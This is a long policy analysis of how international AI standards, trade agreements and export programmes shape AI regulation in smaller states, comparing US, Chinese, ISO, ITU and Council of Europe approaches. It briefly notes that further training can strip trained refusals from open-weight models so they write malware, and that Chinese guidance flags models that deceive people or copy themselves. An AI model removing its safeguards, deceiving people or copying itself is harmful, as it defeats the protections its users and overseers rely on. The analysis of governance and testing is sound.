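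Suppose a developer finds that its new model can write working programs for breaking into hospital networks. It records the finding, estimates the risk, adds a filter that stops most such requests, and has a senior manager sign a statement accepting the remaining risk. An auditor can confirm these steps, and the developer can keep its certificate. This could happen even if the filter were weak, as long as the weakness fell within limits the developer had set for itself, because the standard sets no limits on what a model may do.

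This design is reasonable in that the same text has to work for a bank, a toy maker and a hospital, and no single limit would suit them all. The procedures are also useful, since a company that keeps logs and names a responsible manager is more likely to notice a problem and trace its cause. A buyer in Ghana who has to choose between two unknown suppliers learns something from the certificate. But a ministry that made the certificate the only condition for selling AI would be regulating companies' procedures without limiting what their systems do.

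National standards bodies may have a financial reason to favour standards of this kind. In lower-middle-income countries, testing and certification can bring in nearly 40 percent of these bodies' revenue, and they can sell audits of procedures without building an AI laboratory.

### Testing a model for dangerous capabilities

A test for dangerous capabilities examines one version of a model rather than the company behind it. The testers decide which ability worries them, such as helping an untrained person make a toxin, and write tasks that measure it. They need access to the model, preferably without its safeguards, to find out what would happen if somebody removed them. They also have to try hard to draw the ability out, by rephrasing requests or connecting the model to other software, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless.

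The result then needs a comparison and a limit. Suppose two of 20 volunteers complete a harmless version of the task with a search engine, and nine of another 20 complete it with the model's help. Somebody must decide whether that increase is large enough to delay the release.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor or tester examines | The organisation's procedures | One version of a model |
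| Main evidence | Policies, records and interviews | The model's performance on tasks |
| Who sets the limit | The organisation | A regulator, or the developer if no law sets one |
| When to repeat it | Every year | Whenever the model changes substantially |

SC 42 has also published documents about measurement. One, ISO/IEC TS 4213, describes methods for assessing software that sorts items into categories and leaves the pass mark to whoever uses them. A standard for dangerous-capability tests could do the same, but an ISO standard can take three years to write, and developers release new models every few months.

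Governments have therefore done much of their shared work on testing elsewhere. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya and Singapore are the clearest examples of smaller states among the founders, and no founder was from Latin America.

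In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model and found that small differences in method could change the results. This matters for any government that wants to accept another's findings. If two laboratories phrase the questions differently, one may report that a model is safe and the other that it is not.

Singapore led a second exercise, which tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and checked whether the models refused harmful requests, such as those about violent crime. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The reliability of using another AI model to mark the answers also varied by language, so a laboratory cannot simply translate its English test and trust the automatic score. A third exercise tested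 AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

The language exercise shows what smaller states can contribute. Kenya's participation gave a group of governments a reason to test Swahili, which OpenAI's published results for its watermark detector leave out. But much of the joint testing covered refusals, which depend on a model's safeguards, so it does not show what the model could do without them.

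The network also has no authority over developers. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without the power to act on its findings. The network is not a standards body open to all countries, so its methods would gain the legal weight of international standards only if a body like ISO adopted them. It depends on what each member chooses to fund and publish, and the American member has stopped publishing its research.

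### Facial recognition at the ITU

Unlike ISO, the ITU has governments as its members, although companies can also join and propose standards. Its standards are voluntary and free to download, whereas ISO and the IEC sell most of theirs. China sends the largest delegation to the ITU's study groups, and Huawei has reportedly made some 2,000 proposals there, according to *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*. Someone from Huawei chaired Study Group 16, which covered multimedia, according to the group's ITU report for 2017 to 2021.

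In September 2017 the state-owned operator China Telecom proposed a standard for face recognition systems. Two months later, according to ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), the study group registered a project on face recognition in surveillance. Few outsiders noticed this work until December 2019, when the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* described leaked documents. ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Tripathi reports that one draft covered classifying faces by features that included ethnicity and skin colour. Another described street lamps with cameras, similar to products ZTE and China Mobile were already selling.

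Segal (2019), in *Cyber Week Review*, wrote that the companies wanted to open new markets in the developing world. The United States had blacklisted ZTE and Dahua. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, and African governments in particular may lack the resources to write their own. An official buying cameras can copy the requirements from an ITU document, and a supplier that helped write the document will already meet them.

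The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported that human rights lawyers objected that the drafts went beyond technical specifications and into policy. While a standard on video formats lets cameras from different manufacturers work together, one that lists ethnicity among the features a system should recognise makes ethnic profiling a normal function of the product before any parliament has discussed it. Tripathi adds that an abusive government could defend its system by saying it follows an international standard.

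The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours industry-led standards, argued in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) that standards are not central to the human rights problem. It opposed a government takeover of standard-setting but urged governments that respect human rights to be vigilant at the ITU. Uganda's purchase of surveillance cameras from Huawei supports ITIF's main point. According to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, Uganda had already bought the cameras when news of the draft standards broke, so it did not need an ITU standard for facial recognition to buy them. Price, finance and the government's own wishes probably matter more, though a standard could still make the next purchase easier.

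The face recognition project failed. In March 2020 the study group moved it from the ITU's fast approval process to its traditional one, which is for subjects with policy or regulatory implications. Under the traditional process, the ITU must consult governments, and any one of them can block approval at the final meeting. In April 2021, 19 European states and the EU proposed ending the project, according to the ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021), and the group agreed that month to stop work.

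But the same meeting completed three other standards on video surveillance (ITU, 2021), covering the design of software-controlled cameras, computing close to the camera, and tests for surveillance networks. None is specifically about identifying people, though all three could make it cheaper to build a network on which a government later installs face recognition. The group also agreed to start four new projects in this field.

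Every state that proposed ending the project was European, although the expected customers were mostly in Africa and Asia. Europeans protected people in those countries from a standard that might have encouraged ethnic profiling. Their success depended on a leak and on diplomats willing to follow a technical committee for more than a year. Other governments had little part in deciding what was acceptable.

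### The Council of Europe's convention

Treaties on AI raise the same question of who takes part. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Governments that ratify it promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention could influence what countries ask of their standards, although it sets no technical tests.

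Eleven states from outside the organisation helped to negotiate the convention, according to Schwab and colleagues. Five were Latin American: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. The others were Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan and the United States. No state from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the convention had opened for signature, so they can help to shape the committee's later work but had no say in the convention itself.

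## How the United States promotes its standards

The United States helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, but it relies more on trade than on treaties to spread its approach to AI. It has no general federal AI law for other governments to copy. The Commerce Department helps American companies sell AI abroad in ready-made packages, and the trade representative negotiates agreements in which partners promise to accept American product tests. These agreements limit what a smaller state's regulators can require of American sellers.

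### What an American export package contains

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. One of its goals, quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, is that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The program offers "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a buyer needs to run AI, from chips to finished applications.

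The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency in charge, sets out the rules in its notice *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Companies must apply as a consortium led by an American "anchor member" and cover five layers. The table gives examples for a hospital.

| Layer | Example | Who may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, cloud service | Normally at least 51 percent US content by value |
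| Data pipelines and labelling | Software that sorts and labels scans | No company from a "country of concern" |
| AI models | A model that reads scans | Normally a company with majority American ownership |
| Security | Protection against intruders | No company from a country of concern |
| Applications | The program the doctors use | No company from a country of concern |

The phrase "country of concern" comes from an American defence law and in practice mainly means China. A foreign developer's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is allowed if an American company deploys and supports it, unless the developer is Chinese.

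In exceptional cases a foreign company may be the main supplier of hardware or models, but only in its home country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of Mistral supplying the model in a package for France. Most smaller states have no company that could use this exception, but their firms can be "local implementation partners", which install the system, train staff and maintain it.

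The Commerce Department chooses packages according to the national interest, without a fixed scoring formula. A chosen consortium may get introductions to foreign officials, faster reviews of its export licences and referrals to federal lenders. The notice guarantees none of this, and a consortium still has to win its own contracts.

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but GPPi cites a Politico report in which former Commerce officials said they had expected far more. On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia. By then it was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*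 (2026) counts only 19 anchor companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, because several lead more than one consortium. One package combines Salesforce's cloud service with AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other companies, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

### Whether a package has to be safe

Every applicant must describe how it will protect privacy and secure the software, and must name the American cybersecurity standards it will meet, or "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target market". The two examples in the notice are both from NIST. The Cybersecurity Framework helps organisations manage the risk of attacks, and Special Publication 800-53B lists the minimum security and privacy controls for federal computer systems.

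These standards are useful, and a ministry with few security specialists would benefit from a supplier that already follows them. But they protect AI systems from attackers and don't address harm the systems themselves cause. If a health ministry bought a chatbot that advises nurses on doses, the security layer might stop a thief from reading patients' records and log who used the chatbot. It would not detect that the chatbot recommends the wrong dose when a nurse writes in Swahili.

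The notice does not require tests for accuracy, bias or dangerous capabilities, and it does not mention NIST's framework for managing AI risks or the NIST centre that tests general-purpose models. The package does include a model's built-in safeguards, so a model trained to refuse requests for help with a toxin will refuse them in Kenya too. But the model's developer decides how strong those safeguards are.

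Some buyers may not get even the security layer. A consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but a customer may buy only some of them. On 30 November the department also began taking applications for single deals, for which a consortium needs to supply only the layers involved. A ministry that wants security or accuracy therefore has to require it in the contract, as Pakistan's border agency tried to do with face recognition.

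The department missed an opportunity to spread a safety measure by bundling it, as Wi-Fi did with strong encryption. It could have made a published dangerous-capability test a condition of its support. This would have added little burden for developers that already run such a test, and no foreign parliament would have had to pass a law.

### Chips as an incentive to buy American

Three days after naming the consortia, the department gave foreign buyers another reason to consider them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

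A Malaysian hospital group that wants to run AI on its own servers now needs a licence for the chips, whereas an American cloud company can bring the same chips into Malaysia without one and rent them to the group. If the group buys its servers through one of the 33 packages, its licence application gets priority. No law requires the group to choose an American package, but the other options may take longer.

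GPPi had warned of something similar in August, suggesting that the United States might give a country access to restricted technology only if the country bought American products in every layer. GPPi also offers a less strategic explanation, that the administration wanted to respond to the popularity of Chinese open-weight models but has not worked out how. Administration officials disagree about whether to promote or restrict exports. In 2026 the government imposed, and later lifted, export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. A hospital abroad that depends on an American model has to consider that the government could impose such controls again.

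Two American critics, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), argue in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, because otherwise it will just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If they are right about the deals, the programme has little effect on which standards countries receive, since the same companies would have sold them the same products.

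The State Department runs a separate initiative called Pax Silica, which aims to make AI supply chains more secure. Germany and the EU joined in June 2026. In August the department launched a Pax Silica programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Pax Silica is mainly about where chips and materials come from, so it has little direct effect on the safety of AI products.

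### What Malaysia agreed to

Trade agreements affect regulators more directly. By August 2026 the United States had concluded Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with Malaysia, Cambodia, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Taiwan, Jordan, Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala. Each agreement takes effect only after both governments complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by CCIA, an American association of technology companies, compares the agreements' clauses.

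Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025. In return for Malaysia's promises, the United States agreed to keep its "reciprocal" tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 percent and to charge nothing on some listed products. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, published the full text as *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*. The main text does not mention AI, but four of its articles would affect how Malaysia could regulate it.

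| Article | What Malaysia promised | What it could still require of an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | To admit American goods that meet US or international standards without further testing or certification | Rules on how the product behaves, enforced after it goes on sale |
| 3.3 | To consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" | Anything, since the article covers only agreements with other countries |
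| 3.4 | Not to demand technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business | Source code for a specific investigation, and any terms in a government contract |
| 5.2 | To align with American export controls and stop its companies from undermining them | Anything, if the United States still allows the product to be exported |

#### Accepting American tests

Under Article 2.2 of the Malaysian agreement, an American product can enter Malaysia if it complies with applicable US standards, US regulations, or US or international testing procedures. Under WTO law, the United States has to argue that bodies like the IEEE meet the six principles for international standards. It would not need to make that argument in Malaysia, which would accept American standards whether or not they are international.

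If the country in the X-ray machine example from the discussion of WTO law had signed Malaysia's text, it could not have required a local trial of any size for an American machine that met the applicable US rules. Japan could then argue under WTO law that its own machines deserved the same treatment. The exception for free trade agreements would be hard to use here, since MITI itself describes the deal as narrower than a full free trade agreement. The country might have to drop the trial for everybody, and nobody would check whether the software worked on its own patients.

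That may be a reasonable trade-off if the American test is good. The case is harder when no American test covers a product's main risk. Suppose an American toy with a chatbot meets US toy rules on matters such as lead paint and small parts, but none of those rules cover what the chatbot says to a child. Malaysia would probably have to let the toy in without testing the chatbot first. It could argue that the promise does not cover the chatbot because no American standard is "applicable" to it. The United States could answer that the article covers whole products, and the text does not settle the question.

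Malaysia could still ban toys that ask children for their home address, buy toys from shops to check, and fine sellers who break the ban. This would protect children less than testing toys before sale, because inspectors may find the problem only after children have used the toy.

Article 2.2 covers only goods, so it does not apply to a chatbot that Malaysians use over the internet. Under Article 3.2, however, Malaysia promised not to discriminate against American digital services, though a footnote confirms its right to regulate in the public interest. A rule for all chatbots would therefore be legally safer than a rule for foreign ones. A rule for only the most powerful models would apply mostly to American companies, which might call it discrimination. Malaysia could make a fairly good argument that Article 3.2 does not forbid such a rule, because the agreement bans taxes that discriminate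 "in law or in fact" but Article 3.2 lacks those words.

#### Source code and access to models

Companies worry that a government which demands their source code will pass it to a local competitor. The WAPI dispute showed that this concern is reasonable. Article 3.4 therefore bars Malaysia from making access to source code a condition of doing business.

The exceptions are broad enough for most ordinary supervision. If rejected applicants complained that an employer's American hiring software ranked women lower, Malaysia's regulator could order the company to preserve the code and hand it over for that investigation, as long as the regulator kept it confidential. It could not ask every supplier for its code in advance. Regulators can also demand access to critical infrastructure software when they need it to keep the infrastructure working, and the article does not apply to government purchases.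 If Malaysia copied the AI Act's power to inspect source code on a reasoned request, that power would probably fit the exception.

Testing a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities is harder. Testers want to use the model without its safeguards, but Malaysia promised not to make companies provide "access to a particular technology". A law requiring developers to give government testers such access before release might break this promise. The exception for investigations may not help, because it covers source code and the algorithms expressed in it. A model's capabilities depend mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and it is not clear that weights count as either.

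To get around this, Malaysia could require the developer to run the test itself and report the results, much as the EU's Code of Practice does, although the developer might object that parts of the report were proprietary. Malaysia could also test the version that any customer can use, though it would learn less that way.

#### Other agreements and export controls

Under Article 3.3, Malaysia could consult the United States, listen to its objections and still sign a digital agreement with the EU or China. But under Article 5.3, the United States may end its deal with Malaysia and bring back the original tariff if Malaysia signs a new preferential economic agreement that threatens "essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail. The text does not define those interests. An agreement to recognise another country's AI tests might not count as preferential, but Malaysian officials would still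 have to consider the risk before signing one.

Article 5.2 deals with who gets sensitive technology rather than how safe it is. It could still affect the safety of the most capable models, since companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train them. Malaysia promised to align with every American export control in force, including those it had no part in writing. The United States promised only that it "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account, and in November 2026 it put Malaysia on the list of countries that need chip licences. Malaysia had not ratified the agreement by then, but the listing would not have broken the American promise even if it had.

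### How the other agreements differ

All ten agreements include a promise not to discriminate against American digital services. They differ more on services in general, which probably include online chatbots.

| Partner | Promise on services |
|---|---|
| Malaysia | Gives the United States whatever it promises other countries in trade agreements, except within ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc |
| Taiwan | No new barriers that treat American suppliers worse than local or other foreign ones |
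| Ecuador | No new barriers that "restrict" American suppliers; will also address existing ones |
| El Salvador | None beyond the promise on digital services |

If each of the four required developers from every country to file the results of a dangerous-capability test before offering a model to the public, Taiwan could defend the rule by showing that a Taiwanese or French developer faces the same duty. El Salvador could do the same. Ecuador's promise includes no such comparison, so the United States could argue that any new test restricts American suppliers, even if everyone has to take it. CCIA summarises Ecuador's clause as a protection against unequal treatment, so the broad wording may have been unintentional, but Ecuador's regulators would still have reason to ask for clarification.

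None of the enforcement clauses that CCIA compares sets up a tribunal. A government that believes its partner has broken the agreement should normally consult it first, and may then act under its own law, which in practice mostly means imposing tariffs. The agreement with Bangladesh is the most explicit, since it lets the United States restore the original tariff on some or all Bangladeshi goods if consultations fail. Only the United States can really enforce this deal, because a Bangladeshi tariff would hardly affect the American economy.

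### The arguments for and against the American approach

American officials present their technology as the trustworthy choice. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt says the programme will help build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values". Buyers get suppliers that are not Chinese-owned and, for many products, the best technology available.

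There is also a good argument for lighter rules. A manufacturer may skip a small country rather than pay for a second test, as the Japanese company in the X-ray example might have done. Patients there would then have no machine. A country with few testers can also protect its people better by accepting a competent foreign result than by running a poor test of its own. MITI adds that the agreement protects jobs and exports and reassures investors.

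Critics object first to how the United States obtained these promises. Malaysia negotiated under the threat of a higher tariff, and most of the obligations apply only to Malaysia. It would have to accept American tests, but the United States did not promise to accept Malaysian ones. The United States also kept the right to impose further tariffs for unfair trade, national security and "similar reasons". A smaller state would normally expect firmer commitments in exchange for limiting its own regulators.

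What smaller states agree to matters more for safety than the pressure on them to agree. Accepting American test results makes sense for products that American regulators test thoroughly, as they do with many medical devices. It makes much less sense for general-purpose models, because federal testing of them is voluntary. A state that promises to accept American results for these models may end up accepting models that have not been tested.

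The same agreement shows that a stronger country can use trade pressure to obtain protections if it wants them. Article 2.9 gives Malaysia two years from the agreement taking effect to ban imports made with forced labour, and other articles require it to enforce its labour and environmental laws. The United States could also have asked Malaysia to require safety tests for powerful AI models, but the main text does not include this.

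### After the Supreme Court's ruling

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had led Malaysia and the others to negotiate. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then called the agreement "null and void". This was understandable, since Malaysia had made its promises mainly to keep a US tariff at 19 percent, and the United States could no longer charge that tariff. But his statement did not legally end the agreement. Either side can terminate it with 180 days' written notice, and nobody has reported such a notice. Malaysia may not need to give one, because the agreement will not take effect unless Malaysia ratifies it.

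The minister later sounded less certain. The pact was still unratified in June, although trade with the United States had risen 10.1 percent in the first four months of the year, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In July he said the government would assess the deal and talk to members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

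By then the United States was preparing new tariffs under Section 301 of its Trade Act, which lets it respond to unfair trade practices. From 24 July it charged Malaysian goods its lower rate of 10 percent over forced labour, according to The Star's *Malaysia among 17 economies subject to lower 10% US Section 301 tariff* (2026). The next day Malaysiakini's *Forced labour* (2026) reported that Malaysia had two years to meet its commitments on forced labour. The minister warned in The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026) that a second tariff, over excess production capacity, could add 18 percent and bring the total to 28 percent.

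For a company that sells $10 million of furniture a year to the United States, tariffs would cost $1.9 million at the agreed rate of 19 percent, compared with $1 million at the current 10 percent and $2.8 million at 28 percent. Malaysia is therefore better off today than under the deal, but may soon be worse off. It wants to keep the total rate at or below 19 percent and expects talks to continue into early 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). Ratifying the agreement would not guarantee that rate, because the United States kept its right to add tariffs of this kind.

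For now, Malaysia can legally require tests of American AI products that Article 2.2 would prohibit. But its officials may hesitate to do so during the talks, as New Zealand delayed its tobacco law until others had fought the case.

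## How China promotes its standards

China mostly spreads its standards along with things that other countries want, such as railways, phone networks and free AI models. Since July 2026 it has also had the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It has no equivalent of the American agreements in which partners promise to accept another country's product tests. China's domestic AI rules are far more detailed than the conditions attached to American export packages, but most apply only inside China.

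### Infrastructure built to Chinese specifications

China has built and financed infrastructure abroad under the Belt and Road Initiative since 2013. People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, reports that more than three-quarters of the world's countries have joined and that the programme includes over 4,000 projects. The newspaper calls rules and standards the programme's "soft connectivity", and roads and ports its "hard connectivity". The programme's digital part, the Digital Silk Road, includes phone networks and "smart city" systems that link street cameras to control rooms.

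A construction contract can bring in a foreign standard without a committee vote. The railway from the Chinese border to Vientiane, the capital of Laos, opened in December 2021. A company 70 percent owned by Chinese state firms built it to Chinese technical standards, so trains can run straight through from the Chinese city of Kunming, a major benefit for a landlocked country. But most of Thailand's railways use a narrower track, so freight going further south has to change trains. Laos will also need parts that fit the Chinese design, and staff trained to work with it, for as long as the line runs.

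A city that buys surveillance equipment can get tied to one supplier in the same way. Suppose it buys 2,000 cameras and a control system from a Chinese company, and five years later wants 500 more cameras. Buying them from a rival would save $250,000, but connecting them to the control system would require $1 million of new software. The official who writes the tender will probably copy the first supplier's specification, which then becomes the city's standard. That specification may cover video formats and storage in detail but set no limit on how often the system identifies the wrong person.

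In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) put Digital Silk Road investments and contracts at more than $22 billion across 106 countries since 2017. Both work with the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. That total averages only about $200 million per country over nine years, which could make one supplier's design normal in a police force or a phone network, but probably not across a whole economy.

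Governments can also write shared standards or agree to recognise each other's, so that a product that meets one country's standard counts as meeting the other's. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and is translating Chinese technical standards as a reference for the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. They do not describe the content of the joint standards, which could cover anything from data formats to safety tests. The translations may matter more, because a Cambodian official with no budget for AI policy can copy a translated text, whereas ISO sells most of its standards.

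### What China requires of generative AI

Chinese regulators review generative AI services before the public can use them. The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2023 interim rules require services to reflect "core socialist values" and providers to register before launch. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set out the tests in a 2024 document, TC260-003, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but providers submit their test results when they register, so a company can hardly launch a public chatbot in China without following it.

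TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. One group covers violations of core socialist values, including calls to overthrow the government, terrorism and obscenity. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations such as breach of copyright, harm to people's rights such as privacy, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine.

The developer then writes three banks of test questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions and covers all the risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

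| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data, before using it | 4,000 items | No more than 5 percent illegal or harmful |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5 percent refused |

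The data test is fairly precise. If 6 percent of a source is unacceptable, a sample of 4,000 will contain about 240 bad items, and the source has less than a 1 in 100 chance of passing. Deciding which items are bad is harder. An instruction for making a bomb and an account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings both count towards the same 5 percent limit. The last test in the table stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses every question about politics.

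The Chinese standard sets limits on what a model produces, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own limits. A ministry that wants a measurable rule for chatbots could learn from this design even if it rejects the list of forbidden content. But the tests hardly address dangerous capabilities. TC260-003 advises developers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in writing malware or making biological weapons, but it gives no test or limit for any of these.

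Providers also have a continuing duty to suspend users who repeatedly try to get forbidden content. Other standards require them to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. A smaller state could copy the visible label more easily than the European watermark, because readers can see it without a developer's detector.

Alongside these rules, China has the broader AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in September 2025. The framework is guidance, so companies cannot fail it as they can fail the question tests. It covers several risks that worry safety researchers elsewhere, including weapons and loss of human control over AI. It also treats threats to "ideological safety" as a risk and makes respect for national sovereignty a governing principle. Wong and Fedasiuk see this as evidence that Chinese officials think of AI safety mainly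 as protecting the Communist Party's rule. They also cite a government think tank's safety benchmark that scores models on "sensitive politics", such as territorial claims and historical issues. Their criticism is fair for the content rules, but the United States shares the framework's concern about weapons.

### What comes with a downloaded model

The interim rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. A Chinese company that offers a chatbot only to Kenyans does not have to register it or pass the question tests. The rules still have some effect in Kenya because of how Chinese companies release their models.

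Most leading American models run on their developers' servers, and customers pay for each use. Chinese developers more often publish their models' weights, so anyone can modify and run the models without paying the developer. *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes how Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, rivalled leading American systems on several benchmarks when it appeared in July 2026.

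Developers have adopted these models quickly. On Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, people have published more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 83,000 of Google's, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga 2026). A derivative may be a national project or a hobby experiment, so these counts are better evidence of what developers like to build on than of how many people use the derivatives. AI Singapore, a national research programme, based a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen in late 2025, after using models from Meta and Google.

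Which Chinese safeguards these developers receive depends on where each safeguard operates.

| Chinese requirement | Does it come with the weights? | Can the user remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes, as gaps and bias in what the model has learned | Partly, by training it on other material |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Usually, with a little extra training |
| Keyword filters and suspended accounts | No, the provider runs them on its servers | Nothing to remove |
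| Visible labels | No, the service adds them | Nothing to remove |
| Registration before launch | No | Nothing to remove |

The training data rule probably reaches furthest because a separate version for foreigners would cost too much, as with EU safeguards trained into a model. Few foreign customers choose a model for its views on Taiwan, so the developer loses little by selling everyone the filtered version. Wong and Fedasiuk report that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989 and repeat official positions on Taiwan. They also report that the political slant remains in copies people run on their own computers, even after researchers remove basic filters.

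The slant can be removed with further training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained further to answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity had the money and specialists to do this. A health ministry that installs the original model to summarise patient notes is unlikely to look for the slant, which may never matter there but would matter more in a school history tutor.

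The same freedom lets users remove protections that most governments would want to keep. Further training on a small set of examples can make an open-weight model answer requests for malware it used to refuse. This is also true of Meta's and Google's open-weight models, so the cause is the form of release, not the developer's nationality. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep a filter in front of it and close abusive accounts. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither for copies that other people run, and it cannot recall the model if someone discovers a dangerous ability.

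The fact that nobody can recall the model is also one of its main attractions for a smaller state. A hospital with its own copy of Qwen and the computers to run it could keep using the model whatever Beijing or Washington decided.

Changing supplier is also easier with open-weight models than it was with television standards. When Cuba chose the Chinese television standard, every household needed a compatible receiver. The developer of Sunflower, a Ugandan model for several local languages, built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. It could reuse its own Ugandan language data with either model. According to Munga, the smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train and need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can handle speech, which helps people who cannot read well.

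### Has any government adopted the rules?

Wong and Fedasiuk argue that Chinese regulation spreads together with Chinese technology. A government may copy Chinese rules because it uses cheap Chinese products, takes advice from Chinese consultants and has Huawei equipment in its data centre. This is plausible, and African governments adopted ITU standards in a similar way because they had none of their own. But Wong and Fedasiuk name no government that has adopted the 4,000-item test, the question banks or the refusal limits, and they describe what American companies would face "if" more markets did so.

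Most of the evidence of formal influence concerns plans. In September 2025 China and ASEAN agreed to set up an AI safety network in 2026 and to pursue an "AI Plus" plan modelled on China's programme to get businesses and public services to use AI. The BRICS group of large emerging economies has had an AI cooperation centre in China since July 2025. Neither arrangement requires members to test AI models.

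China is also trying to turn its standards into international ones, which would give other governments a reason under WTO law to use them. Wong and Fedasiuk cite Chinese government figures showing 505 proposals to ISO and the IEC in 2025, and they report that China tried to lead work on 285 international standards. They acknowledge a debate over whether such numbers reflect technical skill or a wish to submit as many proposals as possible. The figures cover all subjects, not just AI, and a proposal is only the first stage. China's WAPI proposal failed at a much later stage.

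If smaller states copied the content rules, American developers would have to build a special version for each market, suppress answers to legitimate questions, or leave. Wong and Fedasiuk object mainly to the commercial damage. In a country of five million, developers would most likely leave. People there would then have fewer models to choose from, and the remaining models would probably come from developers who already comply with such rules at home.

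### What WAICO's founding agreement contains

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could give China's standards a more formal route abroad. When Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping told Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2025 that WAICO would cooperate on "development strategies, governance rules and technological standards".

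Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The 37 signatories are 16 Asian states (counting Russia), 13 African, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three European, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include Cuba, Laos and Cambodia, which all chose China's television standard, and Kazakhstan, which also joined the American-led Pax Silica. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

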